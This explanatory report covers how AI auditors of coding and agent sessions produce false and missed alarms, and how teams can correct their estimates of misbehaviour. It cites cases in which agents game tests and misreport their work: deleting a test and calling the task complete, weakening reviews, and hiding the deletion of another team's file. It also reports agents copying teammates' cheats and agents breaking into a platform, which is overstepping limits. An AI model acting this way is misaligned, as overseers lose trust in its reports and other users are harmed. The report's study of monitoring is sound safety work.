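The same auditor can be useful for one model and nearly useless for another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table applies the formula to four models' cheating rates, with an auditor that catches 98% of cheating.

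| Model | Runs with cheating | Real alarms if $f$ = 10% | Real alarms if $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 46% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 69% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 94% | 99% |

A team that replaces Gemini 4 Hydrogen with GPT-6.2 Astra would see its alarms go from mostly real to mostly false, even if the auditor stayed the same. Reviewers who then stop taking alarms seriously would miss the few real ones. The rates behind this comparison come from test scenarios, so a team still has to measure its own.

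### How often agents misbehave in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The model checked each session for overselling success, such as calling an unfinished task done, and for weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission.

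Of the two, overselling is closer to shallow work. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
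| Weakening tests or reviews | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The low figures on the right give some reassurance about the judge. It flagged only 0.1% of Transluce's sessions, so its false-alarm rate on that kind of session can't be much higher than 0.1%. If the rate was as low on SWE-chat, nearly all of the severe cases there are real. The gap between the two collections could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

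Published rates also differ because they count different things. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all runs. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a related benchmark. Counting cheating per run instead of per pass narrows the gap, but the rate is still about fifty times NIST's. NIST says that its figures show what its current tool detected, and that the tool may have missed cases.

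A collection of complaints doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well enough that users didn't complain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public and classifies 3.4% of them as severe. That 3.4% is a share of complaints, so it is weak evidence of the risk in a given session.

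The rate at which a single model cheats can also change quickly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. A false-alarm calculation based on agents working alone would therefore be badly wrong for the same agents in a team. Removing a cheat from the final product is also not enough, because other agents may copy it from the record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

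### Auditors that mistake failure for cheating

An auditor may flag a session because the agent failed, even if the agent was honest about it. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. It varies what the auditor sees, from only the task and the agent's final report to a record of every action and result. The study found that a more capable auditor was better at telling cheating from failure.

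An agent whose work gets shallower will probably fail more often, which can raise an auditor's false-alarm rate. Suppose the auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest successes and 20% of honest failures. If the agent's failure rate rises from 20% to 40%, the false-alarm rate rises from 8% to 11%. A team might conclude that the agent had started to cheat when it had only become less competent.

Auditors can also be too lenient. While investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, METR relied on AI to read about 1,300 long transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. An auditor that does this may accept an agent's excuse for skipping a test.

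Training an auditor to find more problems can teach it to make them up. This happened in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), which first rewarded an auditor for how alarming its findings were. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The training also had to include models with nothing to find, which kept false alarms low.

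### Using an imperfect auditor

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not where it is vital to catch nearly every case. An estimate of this kind has to correct for the auditor's errors. If the auditor flags a share $a$ of all sessions, the estimated share of bad ones is

$$\hat p = \frac{a-f}{c-f}$$

In the example with 10,000 sessions, the auditor flags 11.76%, and the formula recovers the correct rate of 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, $f$. If $f is really 11% and the team still assumes 10%, the estimate comes out at 3.1%, about 1.5 times the true rate. When the behaviour is rare, the team needs either a very low false-alarm rate or a large hand-checked sample of good sessions to measure that rate precisely.

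To find individual cases, a team can pass the alarms to a second check. If that check keeps 90% of the real alarms and throws out 90% of the false ones, the 1,176 alarms shrink to about 274, of which 176 are real. That raises the share of real alarms from 17% to 64%, but the team misses 20 more cases. The gain is smaller if both checks use the same model or see only the agent's own report, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. The second check should use evidence that the agent's account can't change, such as whether the deleted test still passes when someone restores it.

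Missed cases are harder to count. In the example, the 8,824 sessions that raised no alarm include four bad ones, and a random sample of 300 would most likely contain none of them. Planting known examples is more practical. A tester could, for instance, remove a check and write a confident report in each of 100 sessions, then count how many the auditor catches. The examples should include subtle omissions as well as blatant cheating, since an auditor that spots a rewritten scoring function may still not notice that the agent never opened a file.
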